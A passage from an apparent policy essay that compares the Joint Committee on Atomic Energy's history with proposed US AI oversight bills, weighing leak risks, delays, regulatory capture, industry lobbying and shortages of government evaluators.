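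The same law limited the industry's liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million. The limit is an example of what critics disliked about the committee, which wanted nuclear technology to succeed and pressed for the hydrogen bomb, nuclear submarines and more reactors. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in *Government of the Atom* (1963) that the committee went beyond checking the executive branch and shared in its decisions. The committee's record on uranium miners supports the charge of neglect. Federal health officials began studying the miners in 1950, but the committee did not hold its main hearings on their lung cancers until 1967.

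Congress split the commission in 1974, giving safety regulation and the promotion of nuclear energy to separate agencies. In 1977 it abolished the joint committee and divided its work among several other committees. These changes made advocacy for nuclear energy less likely, but they also scattered information across more agencies and committees.

Congress reused the phrase "fully and currently informed" in 1980 for its intelligence committees, but that wording still let the White House limit news of Stellar Wind to a handful of members. The atomic committee was strong because it had the staff, the budget and the bills in one place, and used them.

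### What stronger checks would cost

The atomic committee did leak. In November 1949 one of its members, Senator Edwin Johnson, said on television that American scientists were trying to make a bomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler was on a train when he lost part of a secret history of the hydrogen bomb written by the committee's staff. Still, the most damaging known losses came from spies inside the weapons programme, such as Klaus Fuchs. Adding overseers does increase the risk of leaks, but the first users' own staff and contractors will usually outnumber them. AI evaluators can also work on the company's premises, with their activity logged, and leave without a copy of the model.

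The objection that rules would delay defensive work applies more strongly to requiring approval than to requiring notice. Waiting a month for permission would have postponed the discovery of the flaws that Mythos Preview found before its announcement, while reporting to a regulator would not have. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use, which could cause some delay, but evaluators already inside the company could keep it short by starting before training finished.

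Capture, in which inspectors come to serve the organisations they inspect, is a risk in all three AI bills. A private verifier with only a few possible clients will be reluctant to offend one of them. The July FRONTIER bill tried to deal with this by having the Government Accountability Office report every year on verifiers' independence. Those reports would reveal a problem, but verifiers would still depend on their clients' fees. Government evaluators do not depend on fees, though a company can offer them better-paid jobs. The SAFE AI Act's approach is therefore less prone to capture, especially if evaluators rotate among the companies they inspect and must wait before taking a job at one.

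Companies can also influence the rules before inspections begin. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation but wanted the law to bind every developer.

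The shortage of skilled people is the hardest problem to solve quickly. The SAFE AI Act would need enough government experts to work inside several companies at once, and CAISI lost its director this year after three months. Private verifiers could hire faster, and the July FRONTIER bill let them subcontract specialised work. Remedies for capture, such as term limits, can make the shortage worse. In 2004 the Senate dropped the eight-year limit on serving on its intelligence committee because members were leaving just as they had learned the subject.
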